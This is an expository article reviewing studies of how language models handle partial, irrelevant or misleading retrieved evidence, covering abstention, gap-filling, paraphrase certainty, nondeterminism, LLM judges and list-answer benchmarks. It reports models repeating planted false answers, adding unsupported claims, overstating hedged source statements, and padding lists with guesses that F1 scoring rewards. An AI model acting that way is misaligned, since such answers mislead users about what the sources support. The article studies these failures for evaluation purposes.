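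Misleading text can also stop models from abstaining. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models received passages with a planted false answer. When they answered, they repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time and gave the right one only 4.3% of the time. In CLADE, the family names encourage wrong answers even though they are true.

### Attempts to stop the guessing

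Withholding low-confidence answers works only if right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Rayeed and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Across five models, the figure was 0.73–0.87 on pages that name the disease and 0.59–0.72 on pages that name only its family. Raising the confidence threshold for answering would therefore discard many right answers along with the wrong ones.

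For example, the antibiotic moxifloxacin is recorded as a treatment for *Klebsiella* pneumonia, but its page mentions only pneumonia. All five models chose a different bacterial pneumonia, and the largest did so with a confidence of 1.00.

Qwen2.5 14B did no better than the 7B version on pages that named only the disease family. Its precision was 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the 7B version. It declined to answer 58.6% of the questions, only slightly more than the smaller model.

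The third attempt added an instruction to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the passage names only a broad category of diseases. This instruction is narrower than a general one to stay within the material, and the three models responded to it very differently. The table gives percentages for pages that name only the disease family.

| Model | Declined: before | After | Precision: before | After |
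|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.4 | 64.2 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18.1 | 56.3 | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 41.9 | 53.3 | 53.6 |

A one-sentence instruction made OLMo, which had been the least cautious of the three models, decline more often than Granite. Its wrong answers fell by about half, from 44.7% of questions to roughly 23%, but its right answers fell almost as steeply, from 37.2% to 21%. OLMo also declined more often when the page did name the disease, with the rate rising from 7.5% to 27.4%. The instruction made OLMo more cautious in general but did not enable it to distinguish a disease family from a specific disease.

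### Butterflies and their food plants

To test whether the effect is limited to medicine, Rayeed and colleagues wrote 900 questions from GloBI, a database of which species eat, prey on, parasitize or pollinate which others. In these questions, the genus or biological family of the right species takes the place of the disease family. One question asks which species the American painted lady butterfly feeds on. The butterfly's page says that its larvae eat plants of the genus *Antennaria*, among others, and all five options are *Antennaria* species. All three models declined without the page. When given the page, Qwen still declined, but OLMo and Granite each chose a different wrong species.

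Family-only pages lowered abstention by 14.3 points on average, close to the result for drugs. The drop varied even more between models, from 31.7 points for OLMo to 4.8 for Qwen, and Granite's drop of 6.5 was not significant. Most of the extra answers were wrong, with wrong answers rising by 11.6 points and right ones by 2.7. Precision on these pages was only 22–28%, compared with 20% for blind guessing, because the models had little knowledge of these species.

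The page edits had a larger and more consistent effect. Keeping the genus name instead of deleting the sentence lowered abstention by 27.7 points on average, and by at least 21 points in every model.

### Looking the family up

A system that recognizes when a page names only the disease family could consult the ontology instead of guessing. It would need to find the family relevant to the question, list its members, and choose one. Rayeed and colleagues tried this on 410 drug facts for which the texts name only the family.

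When they supplied the right family, the list had a median of 14 diseases and included the recorded answer 98.5% of the time. That figure is high almost by design, because they found the family by moving up one or two levels from the right disease, and the list covers everything up to two levels below the family. The right disease could be missing mainly because they limited lists to 64 entries.

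The process fails at the first step. A typical drug article mentions five disease families because it also covers side effects, warnings and other uses. Matching the text against the ontology's family names finds all of them but doesn't show which one the question is about. For 209 of the 410 facts, the combined list was too long to use. Only 19.8% of the facts had a usable list that contained the recorded answer. Adding medical abstracts cut this to 3.7%, because they mention even more families.

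When Qwen2.5 7B read the page and picked one family, the recorded answer was on its list for 30.0% of the facts, compared with 25.1% for always taking the first family on the page. No method of picking could have exceeded 50.0%, because the right family was not among the usable candidates for half of the facts.

*OA-RAG* (2026), which describes another system built on an ontology, also reports that finding the evidence is a bigger obstacle than reasoning over it.

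Even when given the right family, Qwen picked a correct disease from the list for only 35.9% of the facts. A rule that ignores the drug and picks the disease with the most published papers was correct for 46.8%. When Qwen chose the family and this rule chose the disease, they found a correct answer for 26.8% of the facts, up from 10.0% with text matching.

Rayeed and colleagues suggest that a system should give a single answer only when one candidate clearly leads, and otherwise return the whole list. Given the same page, a user might then get a dozen diseases from this system, one from a model that guesses, and none from a model that abstains.

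### Facts with several true answers

Some answers scored as wrong are medically sound. Two of the five models chose Legionnaires' disease for moxifloxacin, which Rayeed and colleagues describe as a real use that PrimeKG lacks. The researchers excluded a drug's other recorded uses from the wrong options, but they could not exclude unrecorded ones. In the lookup test, each list held 2.47 recorded answers on average, and the researchers accepted any of them.

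The right level of detail can also depend on convention. Doctors prescribe lovastatin for high cholesterol in general, so "hyperlipidemia" is a reasonable answer to an ordinary question about its use. The study's own recorded answer varies, and elsewhere it is a narrower subtype of familial hyperlipidemia. Chandak and colleagues note that researchers have clinically identified three subtypes of autism, while MONDO lists 37 and another medical vocabulary lists 192.

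### Larger models and other ways to decline

Rayeed and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so their percentages don't describe current leading models. But newer models don't necessarily decline to answer more often. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 medical multiple-choice questions without documents, with the right option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option 19.2% of the time and the older GPT-4o 38.2%. But GPT-5 reported lower confidence, and it gave wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8 on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

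But those questions lack only the right option and still contain all the information needed to answer them, so a model could reasonably reject the claim that the information is insufficient. The wording of the option to decline also strongly affects how often a model chooses it. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 declined more than 50% of medical questions without a right option when declining meant rejecting the choices offered, but only 25% when it meant admitting uncertainty. Rates of declining in CLADE may similarly depend on the phrase "Not enough information to tell".

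### What models write when there are no options

To check the multiple-choice format, Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 of the questions without options, 40 for each kind of page. They requested the name of one disease, or "Not enough information to tell" if the passage did not settle it. The table gives the replies to family-only pages, in percent.

| Reply | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Granite 3.1 8B |
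|---|---|---|---|
| The exact disease | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The family | 17.5 | 20.0 | 45.0 |
| A wrong option from the multiple-choice version | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Another disease | 40.0 | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| Declined | 42.5 | 32.5 | 30.0 |

No model gave the exact disease when the page named only its family. But the format was hard in general, and the models gave the disease only 20–25% of the time even when the page named it. They again declined to answer less often when the page named only the family than when it named neither the family nor the disease, but 40 questions per group are too few to establish the difference.

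Many replies repeated the family, such as "acute myeloid leukemia" where the database lists one genetic subtype. Rayeed and colleagues regard this as the free-text form of CLADE, because the model presents a category as the answer. A reader may instead consider such a reply true but less specific than the question required. Granite's results would then look much better, since it gave these replies most often.

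Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, train models to give broader answers when they are unsure of the details. If a model's guesses at Einstein's date of birth disagree on the day but agree on 1879, it should answer "1879". They tested this on the birth and death dates and places of well-known people, without giving the models any documents. They used a score that rewards correct detail and penalizes errors. Training improved the scores of three smaller models more than cutting every answer to the best single level of detail did.

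Gemma 4 31B, the largest model tested, did not benefit in the same way. On new kinds of questions, its answers were better before training than after in 1,103 comparisons. In 916 of these, it abstained before training and answered wrongly afterward.

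## Questions the documents only partly cover, and the effect of one instruction

Many questions have several parts, and the documents may answer one part but leave out another. A prospective student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether a 70% average is high enough. The documents might cover only the first two. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models questions like this and scored each part of the answer separately. The study is a small pilot by one independent researcher, with only five questions, but it shows how much one instruction can change the way a model handles missing information.

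### The health-surcharge question

One question is whether someone applying for a UK visa must pay the health surcharge with their application, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members are covered.

In one version, the reference material covers only the first and third parts: the applicant pays the surcharge, and dependants have the same entitlement to the National Health Service as the main visa holder. This establishes only that dependants get whatever the visa holder gets. Both statements would be true even if the visa holder still had to pay for some treatment, but a model can easily conclude from them that healthcare is free for the whole family.

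Mohammadi wrote six versions of the material for each question. Three cover one part of the question, two cover two parts, and one covers all three. The five questions therefore give 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. The other four questions are about the cost of a master's degree, the rights of a student's family, software that applies for jobs automatically, and university entry requirements.

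Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, answered every case five times. The basic prompt told the model it was an advisory assistant and gave it the material. A second version also told it to answer only from the material and to say when a part was not covered "instead of answering it from your own knowledge."

Haiku 4.5 also judged each part. Any claim about an uncovered part counted as unsupported, even if it was true or hedged. Saying nothing about the part was acceptable.

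### With and without the instruction

The table gives percentages. The first three rows leave out the parts that a model refused to answer on safety or policy grounds.

| Outcome | Haiku 4.5: basic prompt | With instruction | Llama 3.1 8B: basic prompt | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71 | 0 | 90 | 6 |
| Covered parts answered, with an unsupported claim added | 25 | 2 | 26 | 8 |
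| Covered parts left unanswered | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| All parts refused | 1 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

The instruction almost eliminated gap-filling, and the models still answered nearly all the parts that the documents covered. Haiku answered every one, while Llama left 7% unanswered. Mohammadi concludes that the high rates under the basic prompt reflect how a model uses reference material when it has no instructions for using it, rather than an inability to leave gaps unfilled.

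The instruction worked much better than the one in the drug study, which made OLMo 2 more cautious in general. The gaps may have been easier to recognize here because the material often contained nothing on the missing part.

The numbers are based on very little data. Haiku's rate of 71% has a 95% interval of 55% to 86%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation assumes 30 independent cases, and these are variations on five questions. Haiku's rate ranged from 40% on the question about family rights to 97% on the one about job applications. One person wrote all the material and the scoring rules.

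Newer models may respond less strongly to such an instruction. In Chandradevan and colleagues' test, a similar one raised the abstention rate of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to only about 17%, but the two models could answer many of those questions from memory.

### Answers that are stronger than the source

With the instruction, the models rarely added new facts, but they still turned qualified statements into firm ones. According to the material, most programs require a score of 6.5, but a model gave 6.5 as the score needed. An applicant with 6.0 might then give up on programs that would have accepted them. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a plain "no", and "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" became a requirement for explicit consent.

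Two models can seem to disagree about a fact after reading the same sentence because one kept the word "most" and the other dropped it. Mohammadi notes that models often drop such qualifiers when they compress the material into a yes or a no.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied this kind of change on a larger scale by having five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one case, a report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. Its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did.

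The rewrite changed the original's degree of certainty in 30% to 49% of cases on average, depending on the model. Three of the five models, including Haiku 4.5, strengthened claims about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. Llama 3.3 70B, however, weakened medical claims more often than it strengthened them.

Larger models had the same problem. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 strengthened 31.7% of them, compared with 49.6% for Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 strengthened only 15.1%, but it raised or lowered the certainty of 46.1% in total.

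Instructions helped less with preserving certainty than with gap-filling. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same level of certainty. This reduced the share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. The models then weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, but they still changed the certainty of many claims.

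### Irrelevant passages and misleading ones

An instruction to use only the documents can also keep a model from answering questions it could otherwise answer correctly. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions about well-known facts. The model was right in 83.7% of 147 runs when it had no documents and was told to answer from its own knowledge. When it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context or reply "Not enough information", it abstained in all 147 runs.

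Passages from a real search also lowered the model's accuracy to 77.6%, slightly below its accuracy from memory. It answered eight questions correctly without documents but not with them, mostly because the search had missed the relevant passage. One question was which team the football player Colin Kaepernick played for. Without documents, the model correctly answered the San Francisco 49ers, but with the retrieved passages it replied that it did not have enough information.

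Fasolino changed the instruction and the passages at the same time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of irrelevant passages. Mohammadi's results suggest that the instruction mattered most, because the same model filled 90% of the gaps without an instruction.

The instruction protects much less against a wrong passage. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan told three small models to use only the context and to abstain if it was not enough. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered no more than 1% of the questions. Setiawan then took a passage that contained the right answer, replaced that answer with a false one, and placed the passage among four others that had no answer. For example, one altered passage gave the year of Mount Etna's last eruption as 1997 instead of 2017. With these passages, the models answered 41.6% of the questions,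 and 63% of those answers repeated the false answer.

Setiawan counts every one of these answers as a failure, which is harsh because nothing in the context shows that the planted answer is false. Joren and colleagues would call that context sufficient. A model could reject the planted answer only from memory, and without documents the three models answered just 12% of these questions correctly.

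Setiawan also tried having the models abstain when the passages contradicted a confident answer from memory. This cut the share of misleading questions they answered to 13.3%. But when all the passages were good, it also cut the share they answered from 79.3% to 33.4%.

All three studies included Llama 3.1 8B. The questions differ, but the table shows how much one small model's behavior can vary.

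| Study | Evidence | Instruction | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | Nothing on that part of the question | None | 90% |
| Mohammadi | Nothing on that part of the question | Use only the material and point out what it does not cover | 6% |
| Fasolino | Three irrelevant passages | Use only the context or reply "Not enough information" | 0% |
| Setiawan | Five related passages without the answer | Use only the context or abstain | 0% |
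| Setiawan | Four such passages and one with a false answer | Use only the context or abstain | 74.3% |

The last two figures come from Natural Questions, one of Setiawan's two question sets. On the other, HotpotQA, they were 0.9% and 27.9%.

### One model that looks like two

The company behind an AI product usually places text called a system prompt, which users normally can't see, before the user's question. If two products run the same model but only one has Mohammadi's instruction in its system prompt, they can appear to use very different models.

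The instruction lowered Haiku's rate of unsupported claims by 71 percentage points, whereas Haiku and Llama differed by only 19 points under the basic prompt. A hidden instruction can therefore reverse a comparison between models. A product that ran Llama with the instruction would make unsupported claims on 6% of the parts of questions that the documents don't cover, and one that ran Haiku without it would do so on 71%. A user would conclude that Llama was more careful, although Haiku made fewer unsupported claims whenever both models had the same prompt.

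In its *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, Google Cloud tells developers that the model may answer from its own knowledge, even when that conflicts with the context. For products that need to avoid this, it offers a sample instruction that limits the model to facts directly mentioned in the context and forbids it to use its own knowledge or common sense. This instruction is stricter than Mohammadi's wording, and a product that used it might leave out conclusions that any reader would draw from the documents.

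### The same request on another day

A model can also give different answers to identical requests, partly by design. It usually picks each next token with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, it should always pick the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

Mohammadi found that setting the temperature to 0 did not guarantee consistent answers. In early runs at that setting, one case received the same verdicts in 9 of 10 runs on one day. Six days later, the model gave the opposite answer in all three runs. This is a single example, but it led Mohammadi to use five samples per case at the default temperature.

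*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two different services, and sent each of 70 requests five times a day on two consecutive days. Every request contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and asked whether the documents met a certain requirement. The possible labels were "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine".

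In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 gave all three labels to the same request. The requirement was to test at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, the model cited a study that used ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In another, it cited a different study, from the same document, that took two measurements per meter, and answered "Not satisfied". In the other three runs, it answered "Cannot determine".

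The table shows how many of the 70 requests received different labels, or cited different passages as evidence, across five runs on one day.

| Model and service | Label changed | Cited passages changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 |
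| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 |

Over the two days, at least one label changed in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service. Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels never changed within a day, but one or two, depending on the service, differed between the days. Only Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, because the other models rejected or ignored the setting. The passages Haiku 4.5 cited changed significantly more often through one service than through the other, but the difference in how often its labels changed could be due to chance.

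The programmer Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order gives slightly different totals. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

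Suzuki tested this on an open model, Gemma 4 31B. With software that makes the results independent of the batch, all 700 outputs were identical. With that software off and eight requests arriving at once, the output varied for 58 of the 70 requests, and the label varied for five.

Repeating a question several times in one session reveals some of this variation but can miss changes between days. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that such repetition assumes the model's mix of possible answers stays the same over time. Two runs of Opus 5.5 on the same day gave different labels about 8% of the time, so one conflicting pair of answers is weak evidence that two models differ.

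### A different judge

The choice of judge can determine which model looks better. When Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rescore the same answers, Haiku's lead over Llama disappeared. The table shows the percentage of all parts, covered and uncovered, that each model handled correctly.

| Answers | Haiku 4.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, basic prompt | 54 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic prompt | 44 | 32 |
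| Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 99 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 87 | 81 |

Haiku's 10-point lead under the basic prompt was already uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1 to 19 points. The instruction still had a large effect when Sonnet was the judge, reducing unsupported claims on uncovered parts from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

The judges differed most on covered parts. Under the basic prompt, Sonnet found added claims in 56% of Haiku's answers to these parts, compared with 25% when Haiku was the judge. For Llama's answers, the figures were 41% and 26%. Haiku may have been lenient toward its own writing, but it was lenient toward Llama's too, so the data can't show whether it favored its own answers or was lenient in general. With the instruction, Sonnet still found added claims in 17% of Haiku's answers and 19% of Llama's, so strengthened claims are probably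 more common than the first verdicts suggested.

Mohammadi also labeled 30 parts by hand without seeing the verdicts. These labels matched Haiku's on 20 parts and Sonnet's on 22. Most of the disagreements were about whether an answer had strengthened the material. Some matches would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

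For Haiku, observed agreement was 0.67 and chance agreement about 0.31, which gives a kappa of 0.52. For Sonnet, kappa was 0.61. Thirty parts are too few to show that Sonnet is the better judge.

The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 judge models with human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. On one widely used test, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the paper excluded from raw agreement but apparently not from kappa.

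Other studies confirm that conclusions can depend on the judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine AI systems. They compared each judge's ranking of the systems with a ranking based on human votes, using a scale on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.17, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.67, and Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.89. Larger models therefore did not always match the human ranking more closely, although choosing the better of two answers is a different task from checking an answer against its source. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that no judge was best on all of its datasets.

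Some automatic scores are unsuitable when the evidence is incomplete. Mohammadi tried RAGAS faithfulness, a common measure of how much of an answer the context supports. It counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement because the context did not contain that sentence. It gave all 20 test answers less than full marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. A comparison based on this score would penalize a model for correctly pointing out a gap.

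## Lists that are too long and lists that are too short

Some technical questions require a complete list, such as all the evidence for a theory or all the trials of a vaccine. The retrieved documents seldom state how many items there are, so a model has to determine when its list is complete. It can omit correct items by stopping too early or add incorrect ones by continuing too long.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 questions that require searching the web. Some have a single answer and others have a list, which the team fixed in advance. One question asks for all countries with a population of 1 to 2 million, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data from 2023. Naming a source and a year helps keep the right answer from changing. Three reviewers researched each question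 without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped ambiguous questions.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each submitted answer with the right one. There are four possible outcomes:

- Fully correct: all the right items and nothing else.
- Correct with extras: all the right items and at least one wrong one.
- Partly correct: some of the right items but not all, with or without wrong ones.
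- Fully incorrect: none of the right items.

### Two different lists with nearly the same score

Gupta and colleagues rank systems by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is the same as:

F1 = 2 × right items listed / (items listed + right items in total)

Suppose a question has eight correct items. One model lists five of them and nothing else, so its precision is 100%, its recall is 62.5%, and its F1 is 10/13, or 0.77. Another lists all eight along with four wrong items, so its precision is 67%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 is 16/20, or 0.80. A user who sees five items in one answer and twelve in the other would think the models seriously disagree, but their F1 scores are almost the same, and an all-or-nothing grade would give both zero.

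F1 also implies a rule for doubtful items. Let n be the number of items on a list, s the number of them that are right on average, and m the number of right items in total. The expected F1 is then 2s/(n + m). Adding a candidate whose probability of being right is p changes it to 2(s + p)/(n + m + 1), which is higher exactly when:

p > s/(n + m) = F1/2

A candidate is worth adding if its probability of being right is more than half the list's current F1. The best list therefore includes every candidate whose probability is above half the best achievable F1. This rule is exact when m is known and approximate otherwise.

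One model could produce both of the lists above, depending on how it expects to be graded. Suppose it is certain of five items and has seven more candidates. Three of the seven are right, but the model can't tell which, so each has a probability of 3/7, or 0.43. The five certain items alone have an F1 of 0.77. Adding a candidate raises the expected F1 if its probability is more than half the current F1, which here is 0.38, so the model should add candidates. Including all seven raises the F1 to 0.80. If each right item instead added a point and each wrong one subtracted a point, the threshold would be 0.5 and the model should stop at five items, which would score 5 points, compared with 4 for all twelve.

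F1 can't exceed 1, so its threshold, which is half the best F1 a model can achieve, is never above 0.5. A model graded by F1 should therefore list every item that is more likely right than wrong, and often some that are probably wrong. If the best F1 it can achieve is 0.4, it should list anything with more than a 20% chance of being right, as though a right item added one point and a wrong item subtracted a quarter of a point. F1 penalizes only guesses below this threshold, which is lowest for the weakest systems, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as strictly penalizing systems for listing many guesses.

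### Results from January 2026

The table gives percentages for eight of the ten systems. Gupta and colleagues report three of the outcomes, and the partly correct column is 100% minus their sum. Newer models have replaced all of these systems.

| System | Fully correct | Partly correct | Correct with extras | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
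| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 12.6 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 20.8 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 20.1 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 | 22.9 | 5.9 | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 | 21.2 | 4.2 | 50.7 | 40.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 1.9 | 71.0 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 gave fully correct answers more often than Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini had the higher F1 because it more often found part of an answer and less often found nothing. Which model is better depends on whether a partial list is useful.

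A single system's lists also vary between attempts. Gemini Deep Research answered 67.2% of questions fully correctly with one attempt per question and 85.7% with eight. Gupta and colleagues don't explain how they combined the attempts, but the percentage could not have risen if every attempt had produced the same list.

They also don't specify which search tools each system had, so the comparison between models is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 has an F1 of 40.2 in their table but a score of 80 in Wizwand's *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA*, a list of published results. Gemini 3 Pro has 76.9 in both, so the list probably reports F1 too. Claude's low score may therefore reflect the tools it had in Google's test.

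Google built the benchmark, and a Google model grades the answers. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, ran the tests. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* announced the benchmark together with the research agent that ranks first in the table.

### Newer models and larger search budgets

OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) gives results for later models from a company that sells access to many of them. It counts only fully correct answers and varies the search engine and the number of turns a model may spend searching. The models read excerpts from the search results, not whole pages. These are some of the percentages:

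| Model | Search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 38.9 | 64.7 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 33.3 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 45.1 | 59.8 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 41.7 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Perplexity | 38.0 | 60.0 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Parallel | 22.0 | 51.5 | 64.0 |

The search budget made more difference than the model. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, got 73.0% with 25 turns, while Claude Opus 5 got 64.7% with five. The budget can also change how the models rank. On Perplexity, GPT-5.6 Sol was about six points ahead of Opus 5 with one turn but about three points behind with 25. Some runs cover only 100 questions, so small gaps may be due to chance.

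Developers who choose their own tools have reached higher scores. LLM Stats (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* lists an F1 of 95.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Partial lists earn credit under F1, so these scores aren't comparable with OpenRouter's percentages, but they are well above January's top score of 81.9.

### How extra items get onto a list

A model may keep adding items after the last correct one, because a search that finds nothing more doesn't show that the list is complete. Gupta and colleagues give simple examples. A list of planets may include Pluto, which is close to the category but outside it. Asked which US states border Maine, a model may name Vermont as well as New Hampshire because Vermont is nearby. A model can also name two candidates to avoid choosing, as in "Canberra or Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

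If two candidate answers are equally likely and one of them must be right, naming both scores 2/3 under the usual F1 formula, while picking one scores 1/2 on average. DeepSearchQA removes the incentive to name both by counting two answers to a single-answer question as a failure.

Some lists contain extra items because the model did only part of the task. GPT-5 Pro was asked which botanists with papers in a certain section of the Sherardian Library never held the post of Sherardian Professor of Botany. It found the list of botanists but did not properly remove those who had held the post. Gupta and colleagues found that models also commonly list the same thing twice because they don't recognize that two names refer to it.

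### How items go missing

In one of OpenRouter's examples, the model stopped searching too soon. The question was which universities appeared in all three of these 2021 rankings: the world top 20, the US top 10, and the world top 10 for arts and humanities. The right answer is Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The model never searched specifically for the US ranking, and it answered Harvard and Yale with a stated confidence of 55%. Both are right, so the answer has perfect precision, but the three missing universities lower its F1 to 0.57.

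An unreadable file can have the same effect. A DeepSearchQA question about the punctuality of US airports depends on data in an Excel file. GPT-5 Pro found the file, replied that it could not open it, and stopped. Gemini Deep Research found the same data and ran into the same obstacle, but it continued with other sources and gave a partly correct list.

Gemini's persistence didn't always help. In a question about which EU country transported the least freight, it identified the countries that met the conditions but could not find the quantities, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly.

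Items scattered over many documents are especially easy to miss. *QO-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 785 questions about 614 corporate events, such as mergers and changes of chief executive, reported in 22,984 news articles. Ordinary RAG retrieved only 32.4% of the articles needed. One reason is that it gives the model a fixed number of passages. If it supplies ten passages and each reports one event, the model can't find an eleventh event in its context.

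Models can also give different lists when a name has more than one meaning. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the question of which films were directed by cast members of *City of God*. That title belongs to a 2002 film, whose cast members directed two films, and a 2011 film, whose cast members directed four others. One model could list the two and another the four, and each list would be correct for one meaning of the title.

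### Which error is more common

Among the DeepSearchQA answers that contained every right item, 10% to 21% also had extras, and the share was no higher for the strongest systems. As a share of all answers, complete answers with extras are most common near the top of the table because weak systems rarely find every right item. All ten systems gave more partly correct answers than complete answers with extras. Some of the partly correct answers also contain wrong items, so these figures don't show the full extent of padding.

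Comparing precision with recall shows whether a list is too short or too long, because recall divided by precision equals the number of items listed divided by the number of right items. In the example with eight right items, this ratio is 0.625 for the list of five and 1.5 for the list of twelve. A list is too short whenever its precision is higher than its recall.

In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 27 models, the newest from 2025. They asked the models for a gene's related proteins, its other names, and where in the body it is active. Precision was almost always higher than recall, and differences between models in F1 tracked recall more closely (correlations of 0.96 to 0.97) than precision (0.69 to 0.86). The questions were multiple-choice and came without documents, so the models did not miss items because of a poor search. They either did not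 know that the options they missed were right or were not confident enough to select them.

Huang and colleagues also supplied abstracts of papers about a gene when they asked models for another kind of list, the standardized terms for what the gene does. With the abstracts, recall fell and the models gave more unsupported terms, apparently because they picked up phrases from the abstracts instead of the standard terms.

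Ji and colleagues found a larger gap between precision and recall with models that could search Wikipedia. On questions without ambiguous names, GPT-5 had a precision of 93% and a recall of 71%, and its list was exactly right for 21% of the questions. On questions with an ambiguous name, its precision was 91% and its recall 48%. In 71% of GPT-5's failures, some of the right items or meanings never appeared in the documents it retrieved. It retrieved a right item and left it out in only 12% of failures. Listing the possible meanings before the search raised recall on the ambiguous questions by 13 points. The test may exaggerate the problem, since it requires an answer for every meaning of the name and many users have only one in mind.

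The event questions in QO-BENCH also produced short lists. Ordinary RAG with Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, had a recall of 25.2%. When the researchers supplied the right articles directly, recall rose only to 52.2%, so the model left out many items that were in front of it. They sorted the remaining failures into four kinds:

- a detail of the event was wrong, often the stage of a merger (33.3%);
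- the list was incomplete (26.7%);
- the model gave no answer (22.1%);
- the date was wrong, because the model took an article's date for the event's (17.9%).

The worst results came from questions that require comparing two lists, such as which firms bought other companies in both 2012 and 2022. Even with the right articles, recall on these questions was 3.9%, and the model returned an empty list for 83 of 91. A user could easily read an empty list as a claim that no such firm exists. Two other answer models did no better. But QO-BENCH's main score is recall, which doesn't penalize wrong items, so these results don't show how often the systems also included them.

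The superconductivity systems of 2024, which gave only two or three of the experts' ten lines of evidence, fit the same pattern. But not every system gives incomplete lists. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) had 20 web agents build 228 tables about Korean subjects, and a closer analysis of three of them found that row precision and recall were balanced. One task asks for the elected head of each of 17 provinces in two elections, so the table should have 34 rows. Membership in a set like this is officially defined, and a model can check its own list against the definition. Most errors were in the details. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 for finding the right rows but only 53.7 when every cell in a row also had to be right.

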